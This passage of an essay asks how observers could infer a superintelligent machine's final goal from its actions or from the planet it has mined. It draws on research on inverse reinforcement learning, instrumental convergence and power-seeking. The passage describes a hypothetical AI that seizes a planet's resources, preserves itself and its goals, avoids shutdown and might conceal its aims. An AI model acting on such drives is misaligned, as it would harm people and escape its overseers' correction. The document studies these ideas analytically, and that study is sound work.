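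This seems to conflict with the compression test, in which stating a goal shortened the record of digging choices. But the goal shortens the record only by helping to predict where the machine will dig, and nothing in the record shows which part of the description is the machine's desire. Somebody could put "choose the site that will increase output most" into the planner and set the reward to zero. The description would be only slightly longer, and its predictions would be the same. The test can therefore show that the machine steers towards higher output, but not whether it does so because it wants higher output or because of a systematic error.

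Observers who only want to predict the machine can ignore the difference between rival explanations if they imply the same behavior in every situation. The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the machine's behalf or offer it something it would value. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with AI systems that watch people, infer what they want and try to provide it. They show that such a system has no safe choice if it assumes nothing about how people plan. Whatever it does, at least one reward function fits the evidence and makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

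People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. The participants who watched the aliens, for example, assumed that an alien would take a short route to something it wanted.

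The obvious assumption about a superintelligence is that it plans well. This rules out the planner that always chooses the worst action and the one that ignores rewards. It doesn't rule out the agent that is rewarded for doing exactly what it does, because that agent plans perfectly. To reject that explanation, observers must again assume that the machine cares about how the planet ends up.

### What the machine believes

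A competent agent with a known goal can still surprise people who don't know what it believes. Beliefs are often harder to infer than desires. The network that Doering and colleagues trained also had to find the places each pedestrian wrongly thought were closed. It scored about 33 on a scale where 100 means finding all of them with no false alarms.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much this ignorance limits prediction. They ask what an AI will do in a new setting, assuming it always takes the action it expects to have the best results. They also assume that its expectations are correct in the setting where observers have watched it, and that the observers know how it measures results.

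One example is an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. About 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. The AI therefore prefers treatment 1. Doctors want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone who takes it healthy blood pressure.

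Treatment 1 has worked for every patient with healthy blood pressure, but it may not be the best choice for patients on the new drug, because people whose blood pressure is naturally healthy may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody recorded. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that both fit every result so far. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients on the new drug and treatment 0 for only 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI could believe either model, because both would have led it to behave the same way until now.

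Observers can be sure that the AI will reject a treatment only if that treatment would do worse than the alternative even on the most favourable assumptions about the untested cases. Treatment 1 is certain to help the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, but it may help no one else. Treatment 0 is certain to help half of that group, or 20% of all patients, and it might help the remaining 60% as well. Treatment 0 could therefore help 80% of patients while treatment 1 helps only 40%, so observers can't rule out that the AI will choose treatment 0.

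They could rule it out if healthy blood pressure had been more common. Suppose 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure naturally, and the treatments worked as often among them as before. Among patients on the new drug, treatment 1 would then help at least 90%, and treatment 0 would help at most 55% (45% plus the untested 10%). The observers could be sure that the AI would reject treatment 0. In this example, the observers can predict what the AI will do under new conditions because those conditions often arose naturally while they were watching.

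The machine could surprise its observers in the same way even if they knew that it wanted copper. Suppose it digs open pits in dry regions and tunnels in wet ones, and then the whole planet dries out. If the dry regions also had softer rock, the observers couldn't determine from its past actions whether it chose pits because of the dryness or the rock, so they might wrongly expect pits everywhere.

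### What superintelligence changes

A superintelligence's goals should be easier to infer than a person's in one respect, because it makes fewer mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if an agent acts optimally, observers could in principle remove all the ambiguity that matters by watching it in enough different environments. If it makes errors of an unknown kind, watching it in any number of environments may not be enough. Suppose the machine leaves a rich copper field untouched for 300 years. A human mining company might have overlooked the field, but the machine almost certainly knows about it, so either it doesn't want more copper or it has a reason to wait.

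But mistakes can also show how strong a preference is. If a convoy with a β of 2.2 takes the high road 90% of the time, that road must be better by about one unit. If it takes the high road only 60% of the time, the difference is about 0.18. A perfect planner takes the better road every time, however small the advantage, so its choice between two roads shows which it prefers but not by how much. To learn how strongly the machine prefers one thing to another, observers would have to see it trade them off, for example by giving up copper to get glass.

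Superintelligence also changes the problem of unknown beliefs but doesn't remove it. The machine has probably worked out whether soft rock or dry air matters more for open pits, but the observers may not have. If they can't tell which theory is true, they can't predict what the machine will do just from knowing that it believes the true one.

Inverse planning is harder still, because it requires observers to know what the best plan for each goal would look like. People can easily find the shortest way around a wall, but they would struggle to work out the best way for a superintelligence to turn a planet into copper. Suppose the observers have two hypotheses, that the machine wants copper and that it wants to explore. They are confident that a machine that wanted copper would build collectors before launching probes. It launches probes first, and then surprises them four more times. If each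 surprise has a probability of 0.1 under the copper hypothesis and 0.5 under the exploration hypothesis, the five surprises multiply the odds against copper by more than 3,000. Yet the machine may want copper and have found a better plan than the one they expected.

The observers can include their own ignorance in the calculation. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that they have misjudged the best plan for copper, and that in this case they would expect each surprise with a probability of 0.5, the same as under B. Five surprises then reduce the probability of A from 50% to about 33%, instead of to almost nothing. If the machine instead takes five steps that fit their plan for copper, each with a probability of 0.9 if the plan is right, they would be about 91% sure of A, only slightly less than the 95% they would reach without allowing for their ignorance.

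If observers doubt their predictions of how the machine would pursue each goal on their list, they will learn little from its individual moves. But they can sometimes recognise a result without having foreseen how the machine would reach it, as a weak chess player can recognise checkmate. For example, a heap of pure copper is easier to interpret than the order in which the machine opened its mines.

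## What can be inferred from the altered planet alone?

The observers so far have watched the machine at work. Others might arrive after all five stages and find only the mines, collectors, factories, computers and heap. With no record of what the machine did or in what order, they would have to infer its goal from the state of the planet.

### An unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how a household robot could infer a person's preferences from the state of a room. In the main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, but it can infer that she cares about the vase because it is still intact after she has been walking around the room for some time and could easily have broken it. The robot can infer much less about the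 carpet, which would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

This is inverse reinforcement learning from a single state. Because the robot sees only how things ended up, it has to consider every past that could have led there:

P(state | reward function) = sum of P(past | reward function) over all pasts that end in this state.

The algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the observed state most probable. It starts with a guess, works out how likely each past would be if the guess were right, adjusts the guess to fit what Alice probably did, and repeats. Like inverse planning, it allows for Alice making occasional mistakes.

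Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time by one of three equally short routes, and one route goes through the vase. She could have made the ten crossings in 3^10, or 59,049, ways, of which only 2^10, or 1,024, leave the vase intact. If she didn't care about the vase, all these ways would be equally likely, so the probability that it survived would be about 1.7%. If she always avoided it, it would certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore about 58 times as likely if she cares about it. If she had crossed only once, it would be just 1.5 times as likely.

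Observers who arrive after the planet was altered might find a mountain still standing in the middle of an ore field. If the mountain contains the same ore as the land around it, and the AI has dug everywhere else, the AI probably had a reason to leave it alone.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds. In one, a basket that had been empty now held two apples. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples, and the robot went on picking them, although its instructions gave it no reward for anything. Robots that avoided changing things picked none.

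In another simulated world, a toy train needed a fresh battery every ten steps. The train was still running, and one of two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries around, because either preference would have led to nearly the same state. Observers who find factories where there used to be forests face the same ambiguity, since the machine might have wanted to build factories or to get rid of trees.

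The algorithm failed in a room where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase's survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when the researchers didn't tell it where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase. Similarly, if a mountain on the planet has no ore and no road nearby, finding it untouched is no evidence that the AI cared about it.

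### How the planet began, and how long ago

These robots knew exactly how their worlds worked. Shah and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but without that knowledge a robot can hardly tell which features of a room someone caused. Their method would also miss a preference that was already satisfied. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this because they didn't put it there. Similarly, if the machine needs dry air and the planet was always dry, observers couldn't infer that need from the climate. Observers could study neighbouring planets to estimate what this one was like before the machine arrived.

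Observers also need to know roughly how long the machine has been at work. When the algorithm assumed too short a time, its estimate of what Alice wanted remained uncertain, since one or two actions could serve many goals. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated how much she wanted apples, because picking only two in a hundred steps suggests a weak desire for them.

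Suppose the factories can make ten million tonnes of product a year and the heap contains ten billion. If the machine has been there for 1,000 years, it has worked at full capacity throughout. If it has been there for 100,000 years, it has used 1% of its capacity on average, and either the heap was never very important or the machine stopped when it had enough. Observers might be able to tell how long the machine has been there by counting the meteorite craters on the oldest factories.

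### Running the past backwards

Nobody can list every possible past of a planet. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training neural networks to run events backwards from the observed state. The algorithm simulates a likely past, then runs forwards from its start using the current guess about the reward. If it guesses that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase is intact in the backward run but broken in the forward run. The algorithm corrects the guess to reduce the difference.

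In tests on simulated bodies that had learned to run or balance, a much simpler rule, which rewards an agent for staying similar to the observed state, sometimes did better than the full algorithm. Given one snapshot of a simulated cheetah running backwards, the simple rule scored 12,443 on average and the full algorithm 5,730, compared with 13,361 for a system trained on the true reward. For keeping a pole upright, the simple rule scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full algorithm 303. Observers who applied the simple rule to the planet would conclude that the machine wanted everything they found, including the holes in the ground.

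Some snapshots contain more information than others. From a single state that included the speed of each joint, the algorithm learned to balance the cheetah on one leg fairly well, but to jump only poorly. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the low speeds showed the cheetah was holding its pose rather than passing through it, whereas one moment in mid-air could belong to many different jumps. By the same reasoning, a heap of bright metal in damp air is better evidence than a tarnished one, because something must be keeping it bright.

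A single state can also mislead when the work is unfinished. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he has been too busy to clean it. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, studied how people interpret such scenes. For example, people who see a figure beside a green key may infer that it wants the blue gem, which it can't reach without the key. Chandra and colleagues reproduced such judgements by tracing possible journeys backwards from where the figure stood. They needed about ten simulated journeys for each goal, whereas an earlier method used more than 300,000.

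Their method assumes that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any moment of the plan, which favours shorter plans. Suppose a plan to stockpile copper takes 1,000 years, a plan to explore the galaxy takes 10,000, and both include a century of building presses. Observers who arrive at a random moment have a 10% chance of seeing the presses being built under the copper plan and a 1% chance under the exploration plan, so seeing half-built presses favours the copper plan by ten to one. This works only while the plan is under way, because a finished state may last indefinitely.

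Some preferences leave no trace in a snapshot. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), which tests whether AI models can learn people's unstated preferences from demonstrations, notes that no single frame shows a preference about the order of actions. But a planet keeps some record of order, since a road that runs under a factory must be older than the factory.

### What an object would be good for

Observers can also examine one structure at a time and ask what it would do well. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argued that archaeologists and historians already work this way. They assume an object is well designed for something, and they reject any suggested purpose it would have served poorly. If a tool would have been bad at pitting cherries, that counts against its being a cherry-pitter.

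One of his examples is the cerce, a device medieval builders somehow used to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable support for the stones. John Fitchen replied that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it as a support would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template, and strengthened his case by devising a better way to support the stones.

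This reasoning should work especially well on a superintelligence, which is unlikely to design things poorly. If observers think a panel is a radiator but it always faces the sun, they are probably wrong about the panel. But an object's use can change. Dennett points out that people now buy old flat irons as bookends, and that the irons compete better with modern bookends than with modern irons. He concludes that users, not inventors, decide what an object is for. If the machine took over factories that somebody else had built, their design would show what the earlier owners needed and perhaps little about the machine's goal.

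### A gear with 223 teeth

Dennett's best example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek assembly of bronze gears that divers recovered from a shipwreck at the start of the twentieth century. He thought it was almost certainly a model of the heavens because it would have made such a good one. Only about a third of it survives, in 82 fragments.

Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer* explains how the number of teeth on each gear shows what the device calculated. One gear with 64 teeth turned once a year and drove others with 38 teeth, which therefore turned 64/38 times a year. Another gear most likely had 223 teeth, according to *223*, an entry in an online collection of facts about prime numbers (Beedassy, 2010). That is also the number of lunar months in the Saros cycle, which Babylonian astronomers used to predict eclipses.

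A maker who only wanted a large gear could have chosen 240 teeth, which are easier to mark out because 240 divides into halves, thirds and fifths. But 223 is prime, so gears that count in 223s need one with 223 teeth or a multiple of that number. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with Venus. The accurate Babylonian figure was 720 cycles in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is also prime, and a gear with that many teeth wasn't feasible. An inscription suggests that the designer instead used 289 cycles in 462 years, which is almost the same ratio and needs only small gears.

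If the gear's maker had no interest in eclipses and every number of teeth from 200 to 250 was equally likely, the chance of exactly 223 would be about 2%. If the gear was for the Saros cycle, 223 was almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 50. But historians who know many astronomical cycles might have been impressed by other numbers too. If ten numbers in that range would have matched some cycle, the chance of a coincidental match rises to about 20%, and the ratio falls to 5.

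Other details make coincidence much less likely. *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Jones and colleagues, 2008) reports that the Saros cycle and one other cycle explain the tooth counts of all but one of the surviving gears. A spiral dial on the back of the mechanism has 223 divisions, some of which carry symbols for eclipses. Scientific American reports that if the dial starts at any of 100 eclipses from the last four centuries BC, all the known symbols match real eclipses.

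Precision is good evidence of purpose only if it took extra effort. *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism* (Woan and Bayley, 2024) found that the holes under the device's calendar ring stray from a perfect circle by only about 0.028 millimetres, but that their spacing around the circle varies by 0.129 millimetres. Woan and Bayley suggest that the maker scratched a circle and rested a punch in the groove, which would have kept the holes on the circle with no extra effort. The near-perfect circle may therefore be better evidence of the maker's method than of the ring's purpose.

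They estimate that there were about 354 or 355 holes, which fits a year of twelve lunar months, and they consider 365 implausible given their assumptions. A rival reconstruction, *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism* (2024), uses 365 holes for the Egyptian calendar and asks whether the device was a planetarium or a calculator of time. People who agree about what a gear does can evidently still disagree about what the whole machine was for.

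These researchers had much in common with the makers. They live under the same moon, can read Greek, and have Babylonian records. Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets* describes how the philologist Albert Rehm found the number 223 inscribed on a fragment in 1905–06 and recognised it as the eclipse cycle. A visitor from a world without a moon might have seen that somebody took care to make 223 teeth, but would not have known why.

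The planet's observers are in much the same position as this visitor. They share physics, mathematics and the local sky with the machine, so they can recognise a dial that matches the orbit of one of the planet's moons. If every object in the heap has exactly 617 grooves, and a nearby scrapyard is full of objects with 616 or 618, the number clearly matters, since the machine discarded objects that were off by one. But if the number refers to something on the builders' home world, the observers may never find out what.

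### Products and by-products

The largest feature of the planet may be a by-product. If the ore is 1% copper, producing a heap of ten billion tonnes of copper leaves 990 billion tonnes of crushed rock. To decide whether the rock is a by-product, observers can ask whether it would look the same if the machine were indifferent to it. An indifferent machine would probably tip the rock beside the nearest mine, and would not wash it, sort it by size and carry it over a mountain range.

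Observers need to apply the same test to destroyed ecosystems. If a forest stood on ore, mining would have destroyed it whether the machine hated trees or never considered them. If forests also died on islands with no ore and no factories, observers would need another explanation. In either case, the loss limits how much the machine could have valued the forest. If it could have spared all the trees by giving up 1% of its output, and knew this, it valued them less than that 1% of output.

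Astronomers look for waste heat because no amount of intelligence can eliminate it. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for civilisations that surround their stars with energy collectors. A swarm of collectors would dim the starlight and glow in the infrared. As *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) explains, the swarm must give off heat whatever its builders intend. The builders need not share a plan, because a swarm could grow out of the separate energy needs of many groups.

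The search relies on an energy balance:

α + ε = γ + ν′.

Here α is the starlight that the swarm absorbs, ε is energy from any other source, γ is the heat the swarm gives off, and ν′ is energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio beams. All four are fractions of the total starlight, and none represents a motive.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, applied this to 129 nearby galaxies and found no sign of a swarm. They had tested their method by adding artificial swarms to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, it could detect a swarm that used 4–5% of the starlight. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms that use a quarter of their galaxy's starlight.

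Searches for waste heat are difficult mainly because warm dust and the surroundings of giant black holes also glow in the infrared. Astronomers can identify dust because enough of it to produce the glow should also redden the light from a galaxy's gas, which waste heat wouldn't do. Even so, Wright (2020) notes in *Dyson Spheres* that Dyson and later astronomers doubted that such searches could prove anything alone, and valued them mainly for finding places to look for radio or laser signals.

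If the machine were still running, observers could estimate its energy use from the heat it gave off. Comparing that heat with the energy absorbed might also give a small clue about what the energy was for. Calculation turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat, while refining metal stores some in the metal and launching probes carries some away. If the collectors absorbed 100 units of energy over many years and only 97 came out as heat, the machine would have to be doing something besides calculating.

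## Why does the early work say so little about the final purpose?

Even an exact figure for the machine's energy use would rule out few of its possible goals, because nearly all of them require energy. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the problem to driving. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all drivers need fuel, so watching a filling station reveals very little about where they are going.

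The general idea goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, use them efficiently and try to improve themselves. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in a sufficiently advanced system of any design, unless its makers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge, and we wouldn't normally say that people who fill out tax returns to avoid trouble have a drive to do it.

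Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that certain means improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Four of these five means account for everything the machine did before it began making its product. Suppose the observers are considering three possible final purposes: to collect as much copper as possible, to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, or to keep alive a moss that grows only on this planet.

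| Stage | Means | Use for copper | Use for pi | Use for moss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and factories | Resources, technology | Ore and smelters | Parts for computers | Shelters |
| Energy collectors | Resources | Power for smelting | Power for calculation | Warmth in an ice age |
| Computers and defences | Better thinking, survival | Planning mines, guarding the heap | Calculating, guarding the computers | Forecasting climate, deflecting asteroids |
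| Probes | Resources | More copper | More computers | New worlds for the moss |

Outsiders would see little sign of the remaining means, which is keeping the same final goals. Bostrom considers it more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself, because such an agent may not care what happens to any particular body or computer. The machine might abandon a continent of computers without defending them if copies with the same goal were safe elsewhere.

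### Regions the machine does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the machine shares out its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action may use up resources, produce new ones or change the state of its region, and the machine can spend whatever one region produces in any other. When it stops, its utility is the total of what it assigns to the final state of every region:

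U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The machine chooses the plan with the highest total. If U₁ is the same whatever state region 1 ends up in, the machine is indifferent to what happens there.

The machine may still have a reason to go to the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that may use resources at first but eventually replaces them, such as building solar panels that later generate as much energy as it took to make them. They prove that if the resources gained this way would let the machine do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.

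The machine may care a little about a region and still sacrifice it. Suppose the state of a forested valley can change the machine's score by at most 5 points, and the ore underneath would let it gain 8 points in other regions. Every best plan then includes mining the valley. If the ore were worth only 3 points, the machine might leave the trees standing.

The paper illustrates this with a toy universe of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X, where X stands for disorder. The machine can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose its goal is to have 1s in the north, where there are four 0s, and the goal doesn't involve the south, where there are four cells with some other pattern of 0s and 1s. The machine burns all four southern cells and uses the energy to turn the northern 0s into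 1s. Someone who saw only the four Xs in the south could tell that the machine had needed energy, but not what for. The holes the machine leaves in its planet are similarly uninformative about its purpose.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine would leave an inhabited region alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They are answering the objection that the universe contains so much matter and energy that the machine would not need to strip such a region. A net loss seems unlikely in a place like Earth, where a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Others have suggested that machines would find it useful to trade and cooperate. In the model, a machine that is indifferent to its neighbours trades with them only while trade brings in more than taking their resources would. If observers found that the machine had once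 bought ore from earlier inhabitants, it might have done so because it was too weak at the time to take it.

The model is very simple, as its inventors acknowledge. It assumes that the machine plans perfectly and stands outside the universe it is changing, and that regions affect one another only through the machine's resources. But it explains why observers can learn so little about the machine's goal from a mined valley, since a machine with almost any goal that isn't about valleys might have mined it.

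### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals would lead an agent to keep its options open. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the value of state s to an agent that pursues a given reward function as well as possible. The formula subtracts the state's own reward, R(s), because the agent can no longer affect it. The multiplier in front, which depends on the discount factor γ, converts the total into an amount per step.

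Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A machine that has shut down for good stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. A machine that can choose between two states and remain in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine such states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

Turner and colleagues work out which actions are best under most goals by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, suppose a machine can either shut down or carry on, and if it carries on it can turn the planet into copper, glass or computers. These four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutting down has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, a patient machine does best to carry on.

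The result depends on several conditions. The larger set of options has to contain a copy of the smaller one, just as any of the three altered planets can serve as a copy of the single shutdown state. The agent has to be an ideal planner in a world with a finite number of states, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. The result can also fail if the agent cares only about the next step. When each possible next state has the same chance of a high reward, such an agent has no reason to prefer the branch with more options beyond it.

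"Most reward functions" also means most ways of shuffling rewards, which may have little to do with the goals builders choose. Builders who wanted their machine to switch itself off after finishing a task might deliberately pick one of the 6.

Copper, glass and computers each come first in six of the 18 orders in which the machine carries on. Observers who see it avoid shutting down can therefore rule out some goals, but they have no more reason than before to expect one kind of planet rather than another.

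### Three ends and the same mines

The same thing happens when the observers use Bayes' rule to compare copper, pi and moss. Suppose they first give each a probability of one third. They think a machine that wanted copper or pi would build mines and collectors with a probability of 0.95, and one that wanted to protect the moss would do so with a probability of 0.90, because mining might harm the moss.

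When the observers see the mines and collectors, the probability of copper becomes 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.34. Pi also rises to 0.34, and moss falls to 0.32. Although the machine has covered much of a planet with equipment, no probability has moved by more than about one percentage point. Another thousand mines would add little evidence, because they would probably be part of the same plan.

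Then the machine reaches the richest ore field on the planet and finds moss growing on it. It leaves the field alone and spends a century digging poorer ore elsewhere. The observers give this choice a probability of 0.001 if the machine wants copper or digits of pi, and 0.5 if it wants to protect the moss. Their probability that it wants to protect the moss rises above 0.99.

But the machine may be sparing the moss as a means to another goal. The moss might produce an acid useful for refining copper, or contain chemicals the machine hasn't finished studying. If the observers allow for such uses and raise the probability that it would spare the moss if its final goal were copper or pi from 0.001 to 0.1, the probability that its final goal is moss is only about 0.70.

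### Clues that resources hide

Observers can infer the least about an agent's goal from its resources when it can easily exchange them for one another. If the machine stored energy as hot water beside a greenhouse, observers could guess that it wanted to heat the greenhouse. But if it fed all its energy into a planetary grid, the same power could run a smelter, a computer or a probe factory. Such a grid would help with almost any large project, as would standard parts and general-purpose computers. So as the machine improves its infrastructure, observers will probably find fewer clues there to its goal.

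Means that serve many goals make up a larger share of any one plan than of all possible means. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and each requires ore, energy, computers, defences and one thing that no other goal requires. Only four of the 104 kinds of means are shared, but they are four of the five that a machine pursuing any one goal will use. Observers who pick one of its activities at random therefore have an 80% chance of picking one that fits all 100 goals.

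Almost all the difficult work in a project may belong to this shared part. Before the machine can calculate pi on a planetary scale or build a copper mountain, it has to solve problems in mathematics, physics and engineering that arise in both projects. It might be nearly finished before it did anything that only one of the goals would explain. A machine could use this to conceal its goal, but the goal may stay hidden even if the machine isn't trying to hide it.

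The damage from the early work is still evidence against goals such as preserving the landscape, but it doesn't help observers tell whether the final goal involves copper or pi.

Observers can also look at how a machine carries out the steps that different goals share. A machine would need mines whether its goal was copper or digits of pi, but if it wanted pi, it might throw away copper once it had enough for its wiring. A machine that wanted to protect moss might choose slower drills that make less dust. Each choice is weak evidence, because the discarded copper might have been too impure to use and the slower drills might last longer.

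How the machine works may reveal something about how it thinks, and its way of thinking may go with certain kinds of goals. Factories that will last a million years suggest that it plans far ahead, so observers might give more weight to long-term goals. This is probably the least reliable clue, because a superintelligence can redesign itself and may adopt whatever way of thinking suits its current task.

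### Does almost every goal lead to mines?

Some philosophers doubt that so many goals would lead to the same behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a means can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but very few try to take over the world.

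The observers already know that this machine has taken over a planet, and Thorstad's distinction helps them interpret that. If agents with other strong values would usually not have gone this far, the extent of the mining is evidence that the machine either lacks such values or found nothing on the planet to which they applied.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence whose desire for each possible course of history is a random number, independent of the others. For any two plans, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources, better technology, greater intelligence or survival.

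He does find three weaker tendencies. One is that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. If a plan could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, its expected value is the average of four random numbers, which is seldom very high or very low. The value of a plan with one certain outcome is a single random number, so it is more likely to be the highest. Another tendency is that, in many decisions, the agent is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, because a future self with different desires might make choices that it would now dislike.

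The third tendency is to prefer actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose the agent may take today's prize or wait for one of many later prizes, and the game ends when it takes one. It will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be its favourite. This preference differs from a desire to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, an agent that fixes its whole plan in advance is much more likely to play, because far more plans begin that way.

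Critics of Gallow reply that his general results leave out why resources are useful, which is that they put an agent in a better position to act later. Even if two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, we can't infer from that how many of the best plans start with building a factory.

An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. A machine has a heap of 100 tonnes and ten turns to change it. By hand, it adds or removes one tonne each turn, so it can finish with any of 11 sizes between 90 and 110 tonnes. If it spends the first turn building a factory, it adds or removes ten tonnes in each of the remaining nine, so it can finish with any of 10 sizes between 10 and 190 tonnes. A machine whose goal is the largest or the smallest possible heap will build the factory. But if each final size has a random value unrelated to the others, as in Gallow's lottery, the factory gives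 the machine no advantage.

Gallow treats the values as unrelated because the orthogonality thesis is supposed to give us no reason to expect some desires more than others. That assumption seems too strong for most goals anyone would consider. If a machine likes a heap of 110 tonnes, it will probably like one of 111 tonnes about as much, and an agent whose preferences vary smoothly in this way usually benefits from greater control. His results show that instrumental rationality alone doesn't guarantee convergence, which also depends on what the agent's goals are like and what it can do.

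If Gallow is right, though, the observers can learn more about the goal from the early work. Mines are weak evidence about the goal only if almost every goal would lead to mines. Suppose the observers thought that mines and collectors had a probability of 0.9 if the machine's goal was copper, but only 0.3 if it was pi or moss. Seeing them would then raise the probability of copper from 1/3 to 0.6.

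Mines are at least evidence against small, urgent goals. In Gallow's example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay the milk by gathering resources. But even a small goal can lead to a lot of building if it isn't urgent. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to check the number again and again, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

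### Could the means become the end?

Another challenge, published in 2026 and inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, is that agents do converge on the same means, but competition turns those means into ends. A machine that wants copper must reinterpret its goal whenever its understanding of physics changes. A rival that simply wants to become more intelligent doesn't have to do this, so it may eventually win. The argument is that intelligence, unlike claws, helps an animal in every way of life, so selection should favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

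Small systems can come to pursue a means as an end. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, in the process, acquired the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

But that agent picked up its new goal because of a quirk in its training, and making it more intelligent might have corrected the mistake. A superintelligence that wanted copper could also build the same computers as its rival in order to get copper. Remembering what copper is would use a tiny fraction of a planet's output. And once the machine had no rivals, the competition that was supposed to change its goal would be over. Defenders of the argument answer that it would still have to repair itself, control its own copies and prepare for unknown threats, but these tasks only give it a reason to remain intelligent, which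 it could do while still wanting copper.

The observers should therefore add greater intelligence to their list of possible final goals and keep the others. The heap makes this goal less likely, since a machine whose only goal was greater intelligence would have little reason to let usable material pile up. The clearest evidence against it would be the machine taking its computers apart to enlarge the heap. Bostrom mentions a parallel in nature, the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

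### How long the gathering could last

Observers may have to wait a very long time to see what the machine does with the resources it gathers. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals might go on gathering them until the expansion of the universe had carried all remaining matter out of reach. Once it had built one probe that could copy itself, expanding to each new star system would take almost no further effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to plan better and strengthen the planet's defences.

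Discounting the future might not stop the machine's expansion either. If the machine could launch a probe in 100 million years, it would now place very little value on both the resources the probe would bring in and the resources needed to launch it. Bostrom argues that both values shrink by the same factor, apart from a constant, so a launch that is worthwhile now may still be worthwhile then. A rival could end the expansion sooner by claiming the remaining matter first.

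A machine that wanted to calculate might even have a reason to gather resources and leave them unused. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this in 2017 as the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy:

energy = kT ln 2,

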